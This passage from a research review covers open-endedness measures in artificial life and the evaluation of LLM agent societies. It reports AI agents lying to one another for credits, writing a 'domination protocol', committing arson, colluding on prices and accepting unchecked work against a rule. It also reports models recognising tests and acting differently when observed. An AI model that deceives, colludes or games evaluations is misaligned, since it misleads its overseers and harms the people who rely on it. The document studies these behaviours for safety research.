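The fossil data came from two catalogues, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, the number of families rose over the long run despite several mass extinctions. Echo's diversity never grew without limit at any of the settings tested. The study concluded that Echo, and perhaps every artificial system of the time, lacked something that lets the biosphere keep adding adaptations.

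Part of the gap exists because Echo limits diversity. A fixed amount of resources enters at each step, which limits the number of agents, and a world cannot contain more genotypes than agents. The comparison also uses different components, genotypes in Echo and whole families in the fossil record. No shadow exists for the history of life, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They also acknowledge that researchers have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, which by itself makes diversity seem to rise.

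A statistic counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, approaches a limit above zero as the run continues forever. This means it has to keep growing at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would count as bounded, although it would never level off. No finite run can show whether a statistic is unbounded, so in practice researchers look at its curve and judge whether it is flattening.

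### Geb passes the test

To apply these statistics to Geb, Channon had to choose what to count as a component. He chose the rules that build an organism's neural network, counting a rule only if the organism would use it and ignoring the parts of each rule that most often mutate without consequence. Whole genotypes were unsuitable because they change length and contain many bits that have no effect, so harmless mutations would constantly register as new components.

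This choice ruled out unbounded diversity, because Geb holds at most 400 organisms with at most 20 neurons each. Geb could pass only if mean activity grew without limit, which Bedau and colleagues had mentioned as a possibility in a footnote but never observed. Channon added this case to the third class as class 3b.

Channon ran Geb twenty times and reported one typical run in detail, which lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. Total and mean activity rose much faster than in the neutral shadow, new activity stayed positive, and diversity remained bounded. These results put Geb in class 3b and made it the first artificial system to pass the test without continuing human involvement.

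Three of the twenty runs were atypical. Two effectively died out, despite the minimum population Channon had set. In the third, a mutation spread through the only surviving species and left its members turning on the spot and trying to kill, but never reproducing. When Channon added a few organisms from other runs, they quickly displaced this species. He blamed the small population, which had room for only one or two species at a time.

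Channon then looked for weaknesses in the test his system had just passed. One was that the shadow drifted, which he later fixed by resetting it. The other was that the test used mean activity, which a single long-lived component can keep raising. Suppose that one component lasts forever while ten others are always young. After a million steps, the activities might be 1,000,000 for the old component and 5 for each of the others. The mean is then about 90,900 and still rising, but the median is 5. Channon therefore argued that the test should also require the median to grow, and with the reset shadow it did in the typical run.

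Geb's passing the stricter test is good evidence that it kept accumulating useful components, but nobody knows what most of them did. Channon could explain the first species to dominate, whose members spin in circles while fighting and reproducing, and some of the "rebels" that turned to face them and attack. He found later organisms too complicated to understand, and in his 2006 account he calls this a significant weakness of Geb. By contrast, anyone can read what the AI agents in a simulated society write, but nobody has settled what to count.

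### The Tree of Life Simulation

*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) shows how much test results can depend on the correction for chance. In the simulation, agents move around a grid, eat one another and clone themselves. The clones sometimes differ in inherited properties such as speed, lifespan and number of offspring. Each value of a property counted as a separate component, so speeds of 3 and 4 were two components.

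They followed the first three steps of a procedure that Channon published in 2024:

1. Measure total activity without any correction, and continue only if it grows without limit.
2. Run a shadow, reset it regularly, and subtract its activity from that of the real world, component by component.
3. Check that the corrected total and median both grow without limit and that new activity stays positive.

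De Pinho and Sinapayen made 20 runs of two million steps each. Uncorrected total activity appeared unbounded in eight runs and bounded in four, and was unclear in the other eight. After correction, none of the 20 passed. New activity was zero most of the time in every run, and the corrected total and median levelled off or fell below zero.

Eight runs that looked open-ended therefore no longer did once the researchers subtracted what chance could produce. Uncorrected total activity can keep growing even when nothing changes. A world with ten components that never change, for example, gains ten units at every step, forever. In the Tree of Life Simulation, a speed of 3 could also disappear and return, and its counter would resume where it had stopped. In an agent society, the number of texts in the library or laws in the constitution would be a similar uncorrected measure, because either number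 can keep rising even if the agents ignore everything they have stored.

This result does not settle whether the simulation is open-ended. De Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye, and they suggest that the simulation might pass if the components were individuals or species instead of genes. It is also doubtful that a new value for speed counts as a new kind of thing. But all 20 runs failed, which puts the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of runs that would pass at 14 per cent.

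### The four MODES measures

Shadows are hard to build because the programmer has to find every place where selection acts and replace it with a random choice. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, offer an easier way to remove noise, called a persistence filter. It works as follows:

1. At a chosen moment, give every organism its own label.
2. For the next *t* generations, let children inherit their parent's label.
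3. See which labels are left, and count only the original organisms whose labels survived.

Most harmful mutants drop out because their descendants soon die. Dolson and colleagues then reduce each remaining genome to its informative sites, the positions where disabling an instruction changes the organism's fitness. Genomes that differ only in parts that do nothing therefore count as the same. The researchers calculate four measures on these reduced genomes.

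| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Change | Count the persistent genomes that were not in the persistent group at the previous check |
| Novelty | Count the persistent genomes that were not in the persistent group at any earlier check |
| Complexity | Find the largest number of informative sites in any persistent genome |
| Ecology | Measure how many persistent types coexist and how evenly they share the population |

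Change and novelty differ when a world repeats itself. If a population alternates between two genomes, A and B, change is positive at every check, but novelty is zero once both have appeared. An agent society that kept switching between two constitutions would also show continued change but no further novelty.

The ecology measure is Shannon entropy. If *pᵢ* is the share of the population that belongs to type *i*, it equals

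−Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

Four equally common types give a value of 2. If one type makes up 97 per cent of the population and the other three make up 1 per cent each, the value is 0.24, although there are still four types.

Some genomes pass the filter even without selection, because some members of a population will always have descendants unless it dies out. In an asexual population of *N* organisms without selection, it typically takes about 2*N* generations before all living organisms descend from one member of the original population. With 1,000 organisms and a filter of 100 generations, many lineages would pass by chance. Selection shortens this time, so shorter filters can still work, but results are comparable only if researchers use the same filter length relative to population size. Dolson and colleagues consider the remaining drift mostly an advantage, because drift is part of evolution.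 A shadow is still the better control for a claim that the new things are adaptive.

Dolson and colleagues also show that Channon's median can be misleading. If selection keeps slightly more than half of the components unchanged, the median rises forever, even if the rest of the population never accumulates anything. The change measure would be low in this case. To decide whether growth is bounded, they recommend fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best one has a limit. This is more systematic than judging by eye, but two curves can fit the same data almost equally well and still give different long-term predictions.

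Some researchers prefer to treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and use measures of it to compare experimental conditions. They give the example of Lisa Soros's work on Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures that must find a region matching their own colour before they can reproduce. Soros removed three suspected requirements for open-endedness and found strong evidence that change and novelty depend on all three. Such comparisons would suit agent societies well because they don't require proof that a society will keep inventing forever.

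### What to count in an agent society

All these methods can count only the kinds of component that a researcher chose in advance, which Bedau and colleagues call the "emergence" problem. They suggest the problem may be less serious in practice because a major innovation usually leaves traces at other levels. For example, a count of cell types would have risen sharply when multicellular life appeared, even if the person counting had no concept of a multicellular organism. De Pinho and Sinapayen also list the need for definitions in advance as a limitation of their test.

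The choice is harder in an agent society because the same event can count as thousands of components or as one. In July 2026, for example, the technology company Cognizant opened the world of its *TerraLingua* project to agents added by anyone (*TerraLingua Is Now Open*, 2026). Cognizant (2026) later described a habit of writing poetry that began with one agent in this public version and spread through about 28 generations of its descendants. They adopted the motto "ALL ARE POETS" and wrote nearly 6,000 poems, including haiku, sonnets and limericks.

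| Component | When it counts as present | What happened in the poetic lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Text | An agent reads it | Up to 6,000 new components appeared |
| Phrase | An agent writes it | One motto appeared and lasted |
| Norm | Agents follow it and expect others to | One norm appeared, if agents expected poetry from one another |
| Role | An agent performs it, and another takes over when that agent dies | One role, the poet, lasted for generations |

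The same run would show a burst of novelty if a researcher counted texts, but one innovation followed by a long period of stability if they counted roles. Both counts are valid, but they measure different things, and a researcher who chose between them after seeing the results could report whichever looked more impressive. It would be better to name several kinds of component before the run and report them all.

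Texts are the easiest to count and probably the least informative. Nearly every text is a new string of characters, and in TerraLingua an author can make a text permanent, so its age may show only that nobody destroyed it. It would help to follow Channon's rule and count only what is in use. The harness can track which texts enter each prompt, so a text could gain activity only in steps when an agent reads it. Cognizant estimates that agents read the poems 127,000 times, or about 21 times each, which is better evidence that the poems mattered than how many there were.

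Phrases are also easy to count, but an idea can survive a change in wording. Norms are closer to what alignment researchers care about. Researchers need evidence of what agents do and expect to identify a norm, because a written rule that everyone ignores is not one. Roles need a similar check. In *Emergence World*, the designers assigned all ten roles, so having a conflict mediator on the last day would not be an innovation. If an agent with a different assignment took over the mediator's work after the mediator died, that would at least show that the role could outlast its first holder.

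### TerraLingua's novelty scores

The original *TerraLingua* experiments used an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores what agents did, to decide which texts were new. The judge compared each text with all earlier texts in the same run and scored it from 0, for a repetition of an existing pattern, to 5, for a completely new purpose or function. The researchers averaged five scores for each text. They also instructed the judge to ignore paraphrases, which addresses the problem of strings that differ only in wording.

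Most texts scored zero. In the core condition, 0.21 per cent scored above 4.2, the threshold for high novelty. The share was 1.06 per cent with abundant food, 0.98 per cent when each text cost energy, and 0.12 per cent in INERT, where agents couldn't read texts.

These percentages are hard to compare because early texts are more easily rated as novel. At step 0 of one run, an agent wrote "Hello, I'm alive!" and received a 5, since nothing came before it. If every run had ten highly novel texts near the start and none later, they would make up 1 per cent of a run with 1,000 texts and 0.2 per cent of a run with 5,000. Longer runs with more texts would look less creative. This fits the results for INERT, which had long runs and many texts, and for the abundant condition, which had short runs. It doesn't fit the creative condition, where runs were shortest but only 0.19 per cent of texts were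 highly novel, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

An average over the whole run also doesn't show whether novelty continued. A society that produces all its novel texts early and then repeats itself is not open-ended, so the number of highly novel texts in each successive block of, say, 100 steps would be a more useful measure.

*TerraLingua* measures the complexity of texts as well as their novelty, because random output can be new without leading to further developments. Its complexity score combines the rarity of a text's words, its size after compression, how unpredictable it is to an older language model, and how deeply its sentences nest. The core condition scored 0.68, against 0.60 for INERT. However, a string of random words could score well on the first three components. The MODES measure avoids this problem in genomes by counting only the parts that affect the organism. The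 nearest equivalent for a text would be to delete one sentence at a time and see whether readers behave differently.

### Inferred ancestry

TerraLingua tested whether agents built on earlier work by having an LLM judge reconstruct the ancestry of each text. The judge received the reasoning, memory and surroundings of the agent that wrote the text, along with a list of possible ancestors, and rated its confidence in each link from 0 to 1. TerraLingua kept links rated at least 0.7 and measured the longest chain of descent in each run.

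| Condition | Average length of the longest chain |
|---|---|
| Long memory | 200 |
| Core | 175 |
| No motivation | 152 |
| Abundance | 102 |
| INERT | 51 |

The lowest figure is the most interesting, because agents in INERT couldn't read any texts and the judge still found chains of 51. Some of these links may be real, since an agent could remember what it had written itself or hear about a text in a message. Others may be similar texts that agents wrote independently, which the judge mistook for descent. Since a chain of 51 can arise without any reading, the length of the chain in the core condition doesn't by itself measure written culture. The difference of 124 between the two conditions is more informative. It probably reflects reuse of texts, although the conditions also differed in how long their worlds lasted and how many texts they produced.

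Long chains are also very sensitive to mistakes. If each link were correct 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 175 links would be entirely correct only 17 per cent of the time. Choosing the longest chain makes this worse, because a false link can join two shorter chains into one long one. As a randomised check, the researchers could give the judge some candidate ancestors that the author had never encountered and count how often it chose them.

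It is also unclear how closely the judge's assessments match people's. *TerraLingua* describes a comparison between its analyses and human assessments but gives no results from it. Without those results, the novelty scores and family trees are best read as one model's consistent judgments. They are still useful for comparing conditions if the judge makes similar mistakes in each.

### Whether alignment claims need these measures

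Suppose that an agent society runs for a week without harm, and a company wants to leave a similar one running for a year. How far the company can trust the week-long run depends on whether the society is still changing. If agents adopt ten new norms a week, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being harmful, there is a 95 per cent chance that the first week produces no harmful norms. Over a year, with 520 new norms, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one is harmful. If the society had stopped inventing norms after the first week, the rest of the year would have added no risk from new norms.

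TerraLingua may be an example, because its examples of agents trying to organise a regime come from very late in a run limited to 3,000 steps. At step 2,599 an agent wrote a "domination protocol", which included eliminating rival groups, and at step 2,603 another text contained an order for all agents to report to one location or face "decisive action". Other agents answered with manifestos for freedom. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 2,500 would have missed this exchange. Agents had made threats much earlier, including a claim to territory at step 4, so the late texts may be a new stage of organisation or only a more elaborate version of the earlier threats. The danger is hard to assess without answering this question about components.

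One argument against measuring open-endedness is that a single harmful act can matter on its own. The false warning about food in TerraLingua shows that the model can deceive other agents in such a setting, even if the society produced nothing else of interest. Similarly, if an agent deletes a company's records on its first day, the deletion matters whether or not diversity was bounded.

A society can also be harmful without being open-ended. Purchasing agents that settled into fixing prices and never changed again would produce no novelty, but they would keep breaking the law.

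The filters that make measures of open-endedness reliable could also hide what safety researchers are looking for. A persistence filter discards anything that leaves no descendants, including an act of sabotage that no other agent copies. Activity statistics treat an innovation as important if it lasts, but a harmful act may last for a single step. The measures also don't distinguish good from bad, so 6,000 poems would outweigh one attempt to disable a monitor. Researchers should therefore search the complete logs for harmful acts and use the filtered data to study long-term change.

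Both arguments are right, but they apply to different claims. Researchers can report that an agent lied without measuring open-endedness, but to claim that a society will remain safe, they need evidence about whether it is still changing. Even a flat curve provides limited reassurance, as the long quiet periods in Tierra showed.

For safety purposes, counting kinds of harmful act may be more useful than counting everything a society produces. A standard estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, often used for undiscovered species, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a log contains 200 violations, and ten kinds of violation occurred only once, the chance that the next violation will be of a new kind is about 5 per cent. The estimate assumes that violations are independent and that the society has stopped changing.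 Researchers could check this by letting a few worlds run several times longer than the rest. If, in several of these worlds, new kinds made up clearly more than 5 per cent of the violations in the extra time, the shorter runs would be a poor guide to what the society might do later.

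## Misreading judges and agents that notice the test

Violations such as punches and thefts are easy to count in a simulated town's log because each one is a separate command. A lie looks like any other message, so researchers with tens of thousands of messages usually ask an LLM judge to find the lies. The judge can misread the messages. Even a judge that makes no mistakes can produce misleading results if the agents behaved as they did because they had recognised a test.

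### The deception audit in Emergence World

*Emergence World* gave every action in its five published runs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50 at a time, and asked it to mark deliberate lies. The judge marked 81 actions, and the researchers checked each one against the town's records, which included every credit earned, sent or stolen, every vote and every action.

Most of the confirmed lies were false claims of poverty. An agent would tell others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, while the ledger showed that it had credits to spend.

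| World | Flags | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False alarms | Uncheckable | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 18 of 18 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 12 of 19 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Total | 81 | 39 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 39 of 53 |

The last column leaves out uncheckable flags and declared experiments, in which Claude agents agreed to publish a false claim and see how others responded. Of the remaining flags, 74 per cent were correct, or 60 per cent without the Claude world. If the experiments count as deception, the overall share is 50 of 64, or 78 per cent.

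Some of the judge's false alarms were about accusations that were true. One Gemini agent complained that another had stolen five credits and committed arson. Both crimes had happened, but the judge labelled the complaint a fabrication. Other false alarms were about offers to buy votes, which are misconduct but not lies. Agents can truthfully report crimes only where crimes happen, which helps to explain why the judge raised no false alarms in the Claude world. The same judge would make victims and witnesses in a violent world look dishonest.

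The records can prove that a statement was false, but a lie also requires the speaker to know that it is false. One Grok agent repeatedly claimed to be dying and asked for a credit while it held about 15. It did this for too long for an out-of-date balance in its prompt to be the explanation. Two seconds after a transfer failed, an agent in the mixed world announced that it had sent the credit. That agent may have lied, or it may have overlooked an error message.

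Nobody knows how many lies the judge missed. It received actions in batches of 50, with at most 300 characters of detail on each and nothing from outside the batch, so it could easily miss a lie that contradicted something from the previous day. Nine requests to the judge failed, and each time the software recorded all 50 actions as innocent. The judge also belonged to the same model family as the agents in the Gemini world. It caught every punch, theft and arson, but each of these has its own command, so this success is little evidence that it could catch lies.

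To estimate the number of missed lies, the researchers could read a random sample of the roughly 70,400 actions that the judge did not flag. If they read 300 and found no lies, up to 1 per cent of the rest, or about 700 actions, could still be lies. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the judge had missed fewer lies than the 39 it found, they would have to read more than 5,000 actions without finding a lie. Sampling only messages and public posts would reduce the work by excluding actions that can't contain lies, such as walking to the library.

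### Which world behaved worst?

The Claude world had no recorded crimes, the fewest of the five worlds, and the Gemini world had the most. But the Claude world also had the most confirmed cases of deception, with 18 compared to 5 in the Gemini world. A company that chose a model for its agents by the crime figures alone would not learn that the Claude agents had tricked one another out of credits.

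The deception ranking is fragile, however. A false plea sent to five agents counts as five cases, and all 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The Grok world had only four confirmed cases, but it lasted about four days, so its rate was roughly one a day, similar to the Claude world's. If all nine uncheckable flags in the mixed world were lies, that world would have 21 cases and overtake the Claude world. The judge flagged nothing in the Claude world during the first nine days, so a one-week study would have found neither crime nor deception there.

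*Emergence World* has too few episodes to show which model is more deceptive. It concludes that the tendency to deceive depends on the model, because Gemini agents were responsible for 10 of the 12 confirmed cases in the mixed world and Claude agents for none. But in the single-model worlds, Claude agents had more than three times as many confirmed cases as Gemini agents.

Counting attempts also gives a different picture from counting completed acts. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five worlds, the records show only two confirmed vote trades and no completed bribes. In one of the trades, the recipient later returned the payment. A study of how corruption affects a town's decisions should count completed deals, but a study of alignment should also count offers, because they show what an agent will try even if nobody accepts.

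### How far to trust an LLM judge

Researchers can use a ledger to check only claims about what the simulated world records. For other judgements, they usually compare the judge's verdicts with people's, but percentage agreement can be misleading when violations are rare.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, gives a clear example. One of its judges looked for mistakes by simulated users and agreed with a person in 77 of 100 cases. The person had found no mistake in 90 of them, so a judge that always answered "no mistake" would have agreed 90 times. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa,

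κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For this judge it was 0.142.

People also disagree with one another. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and a language model labelled errors in records of agents solving reasoning problems. The two people agreed on 86.8 per cent of the labels, with a kappa of 0.472, which is only moderate agreement. The model agreed with each person 88.0 per cent of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.538. Labels such as "coercion" or "religion" are probably no easier to agree on, so researchers should check that people can apply them consistently before giving them to a judge.

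Fixed criteria can help judges. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge notes listing what an agent had to achieve, and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between the judge and a human rater. Those figures are generous because ambiguous cases counted as agreement, but the approach is sensible. In a simulated town, "Did the agent state a balance that differs from the ledger?" is a much better question for a judge than "Was the agent deceptive?"

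The direction of a judge's errors also matters. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 75 of 80 computer tasks. It never passed a task that people had failed, but it failed 5 of the 20 that they had passed, so it undercounted successes. A judge of misconduct that similarly missed a quarter of the cases would make agents look safer than they were.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines the defects that judges miss in the conversations of commercial AI agents. It distinguishes defects visible in a single turn from those that appear only when several turns are compared. It also argues that researchers should use a judge's miss rate to correct their results, not just report it. For example, a judge that catches one lie in five and finds 39 has probably missed about 156.

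However, a miss rate measured in one study may be wrong for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so researchers cannot generally apply rates measured on one agent to another. The false alarms in Emergence World illustrate this, since they occurred only in worlds with crime. The paper recommends having people check a random sample of the new records, and reporting several possible rankings when the errors leave the order uncertain.

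A judge may also favour transcripts written by related models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 graded transcripts more leniently when told that another Claude had written them. To measure this bias, the researchers showed a judge the same transcript of bad behaviour under two different author names. They found no significant bias in Mythos 5. Because the text is identical under both names, this test cannot detect a preference for a familiar writing style.

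A second judge from another company helps check for both kinds of bias. Petri, an open-source tool for testing models' behaviour, averages the scores of three judges from different providers. Researchers should still read the transcripts where the scores differ, because an average hides the differences. In Emergence World, running a second judge on the Gemini world would be a cheap way to find out whether the first was lenient there.

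### Avida's test environment

Better judges don't help if the subjects behave differently during a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria encountered this problem in Avida, even though its organisms have no concept of a test.

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. An organism can succeed by copying itself faster or by becoming less vulnerable to harmful mutations, and he wanted to study only the second. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

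Copying rates stayed constant for a while, as intended, but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They appeared not to reproduce, so they passed the test, and then they reproduced quickly in the main world.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main world. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Some organisms now sometimes skipped the tasks that made them faster, so they could pass the test by luck. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage during the run and deleting any organism that would have out-reproduced its ancestors.

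Ofria's filter removed organisms that were fast in the test, so the only fast organisms left were those that slowed down during it. None of them intended to deceive him. Training could in principle have a similar effect on a language model if it penalised bad behaviour only in situations that looked like tests. The case also shows that a more realistic test may not be enough, and that it is safer to measure behaviour in the world where it matters. For an agent society, that means relying more on the log of the whole run than on separate interviews with copies of the agents.

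### How well language models recognise tests

Language models can often recognise a test from its text alone. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and showed them to 12 models with questions such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or an assessment. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and within each company's models the newest did best.

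These scores may overstate how often models think about tests without being asked, because the researchers asked them directly. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit, provided the model answers honestly. The evaluations also included many short questions and answers, while the real agent transcripts were mostly coding sessions, so a model could score well partly by recognising the type of task. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also affected the ratings, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use.

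A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, paired real data with synthetic imitations and gave the pairs to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the model picked the real data 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Yet in the institute's main test of whether the model would sabotage safety research, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test. The institute had made the test more realistic, which reduced such remarks but barely affected the model's ability to recognise a test when asked.

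Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. A linear probe is a simple formula that classifies a text from the numbers a model computes while reading it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could separate evaluation prompts from real ones in all six models tested, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale as before. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that they use it.

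Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 with probes, with a tool that translates internal activity into text, and by asking the model at the end of a transcript. The three measures were only weakly correlated, so a researcher's choice of measure could change which runs they conclude the model had recognised as tests.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Anthropic tested this by altering the model's internal activity. The researchers measured how that activity differed between sentences that involve being tested or observed and similar sentences that do not. They then subtracted a small part of the difference from the model's activity while it worked through 200 scenarios, many of which had previously led it to mention testing.

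They tried three such differences. The clearest result came from the one based on descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed. Suppressing it made Mythos 5 mention testing less and misbehave somewhat more. For example, the model more readily accepted claims of permission it couldn't verify. In the transcripts that changed most, it often still identified the problem while reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may affect whether the model acts on its concerns more than whether it has them.

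The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The other two differences had smaller and less consistent effects. Some control differences, based on irrelevant pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving, also changed the amount of misbehaviour, in some cases about as much as the main difference did, though never more. Even so, it would be risky to assume that the model's good behaviour in these scenarios was independent of its awareness.

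Developers now treat models' awareness of being tested as a limit on their own results. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, explaining that the model had often said it was being tested and that its behaviour might therefore not be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 voices this awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

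The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises the same doubt about GPT-6 Astra, arguing that evaluation awareness makes the result of one alignment test hard to interpret. The test, part of OpenAI's main evidence for the model's alignment, placed a forbidden prize in the software around a difficult hacking problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider that lack together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

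### A fiction or a test

A model that recognises a fiction believes that nobody real can get hurt, while one that recognises a test believes that somebody will judge what it does. A model can hold either belief without the other. A person may ask it to help write a crime novel without testing it, and a company may grade its work on real customers' requests. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside a scenario's story, which is much closer to recognising a test than a fiction.

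The best evidence from a group of agents comes from Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing vending-machine businesses and can email one another. The testing company Andon Labs told the agents to maximise their profits relative to their competitors' and said that only the most profitable would continue to operate. In a contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price fixing. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, but its rate of collusion was still more than double Opus 4.8's after adjusting for the number of emails.

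Anthropic reports that Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it anyway. The model also considered not paying a customer because the customers were only part of the simulation. This suggests that recognising the fiction made some misconduct easier to justify, though the model still refused to commit insurance fraud. The threat of shutdown may also have contributed, so Andon Labs could isolate the effect of the fiction only by varying how real the customers seemed while keeping the threat the same.

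In Emergence World, the software presented the town as a kind of fiction. The description of the punch command refers to "another character", and the description of arson includes an instruction to use it only if the agent's character "is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent that set a fire might have been playing such a character. The wording can't explain the differences between the worlds by itself, because all the agents received the same descriptions, but some models may be more inclined to treat the town as a story. None of the study's eleven indicators measures whether the agents thought the town was real or thought someone was grading them.

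If the Gemini agents thought they were writing a story, their crimes would be weaker evidence that they would harm real people. The crimes would still be a warning, because a deployed agent knows its surroundings mainly through text and could mistake a real customer for a fictional one. Good behaviour in a fiction is also ambiguous. Fable 5's refusal to commit fraud is reassuring because the model refused even though it believed nobody would suffer, but an agent that is only playing an honest shopkeeper might behave differently in another role.

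If the Claude agents instead thought they were in a safety test, their lack of crime would be weaker evidence of what they would do unobserved. Misbehaviour is stronger evidence of a problem when an agent expects someone to grade its conduct than when it thinks nobody is watching. But this depends on what the agent expects the grader to reward. In a business game scored on profit, it may think ruthless behaviour is the correct answer.

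A test that the model recognises can still be informative if the same situation in real life would make the model equally suspicious. Anthropic makes this argument about its most extreme scenarios, such as finding that another model has been scheming. It cannot yet check the argument, because it has no reliable collection of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

Researchers could use branch runs to study whether agents in a simulated society think the other residents are real and whether they think anyone is grading them. They would first question copies of the agents, which would leave the original run undisturbed. They could then replace "character" with "resident" in half of the branches, and remove the software's remark about destruction, revenge and chaos from half of the branches with each wording. If arson became rare only in the branches without the remark, the remark would be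 the likely cause. If it became rare in all the branches that used "resident", the agents had probably been playing a role when they set the fires.

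## What each kind of alignment claim requires

Branch runs could show why agents in a simulated town set fires, but a developer usually wants to know something broader, such as whether the company's own agents will cause harm once customers rely on them. To get from "this society did X" to a claim of that kind, a researcher needs five premises:

1. X occurred.
2. The agents produced it.
3. Interaction between the agents caused it.
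4. It reflects a stable tendency of the model.
5. That tendency carries over to deployment.

Any of these can be false even if all the earlier ones are true. A recent experiment on collusion shows how by testing several of them separately.

### Agents that accepted unchecked work

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) gave pairs of agents a series of programming tasks. In each episode, both agents checked a piece of code for bugs, described their findings to each other in messages of up to 200 characters, and then accepted or rejected each other's work. A rule allowed them to accept only on the basis of the partner's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, so neither agent could send one, and they could follow the rule only by rejecting. But agents earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the partner's work, so accepting usually earned more points.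 Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted.

Once a pair of agents had colluded twice, Cahyono saved their history and restarted the pair from it under different conditions. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Condition after the restart | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
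|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message for each unverified acceptance | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and a fresh agent replaces one of the pair | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. When Cahyono removed the character limit and planted faulty work, agents that had previously colluded read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

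### Objections to the premises

Readers can dispute whether the agents colluded, but not that they accepted the work, because the log records each verdict. Accepting a summary may have been a sensible response to a badly designed job, and Cahyono treats the start of the behaviour as a reasonable adaptation and only its persistence as a problem. A researcher can avoid much of this dispute by defining X as an act, such as "accepted work without the complete log", so that readers who reject the word "collusion" still learn something. This is harder when X is a religion or a government. A convincing transcript doesn't settle the matter either. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticises treating plausible dialogue as evidence that a simulation is realistic.

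Cahyono set an impossible rule and a reward for breaking it, and unrewarded pairs never colluded, so a sceptic could argue, with some truth, that this design produced the behaviour. But the agents had instructions to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so they disobeyed those instructions when they broke the rule. The premise still holds if the claim includes what the experimenter supplied and says that, given this rule and this reward, the agents chose to accept. On a public platform such as Moltbook, researchers have a more basic problem, because a person may have written the message.

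The evidence that interaction caused the behaviour is weaker than the word "collusion" implies. Each agent also received feedback on its own verdicts, so two agents could separately have learned that accepting was rewarded. While the reward continued, fresh GPT-6-Luna agents accepted 40 per cent of the time beside an experienced colluder and 31 per cent beside another fresh agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For DeepSeek, both figures were 79 per cent. Only Gemini showed a clear partner effect, with fresh agents accepting 49 per cent of the time beside an experienced colluder and 22 per cent beside another fresh agent. Collusion returned faster when one experienced agent remained, but that agent was already accepting, so only the newcomer had to change.

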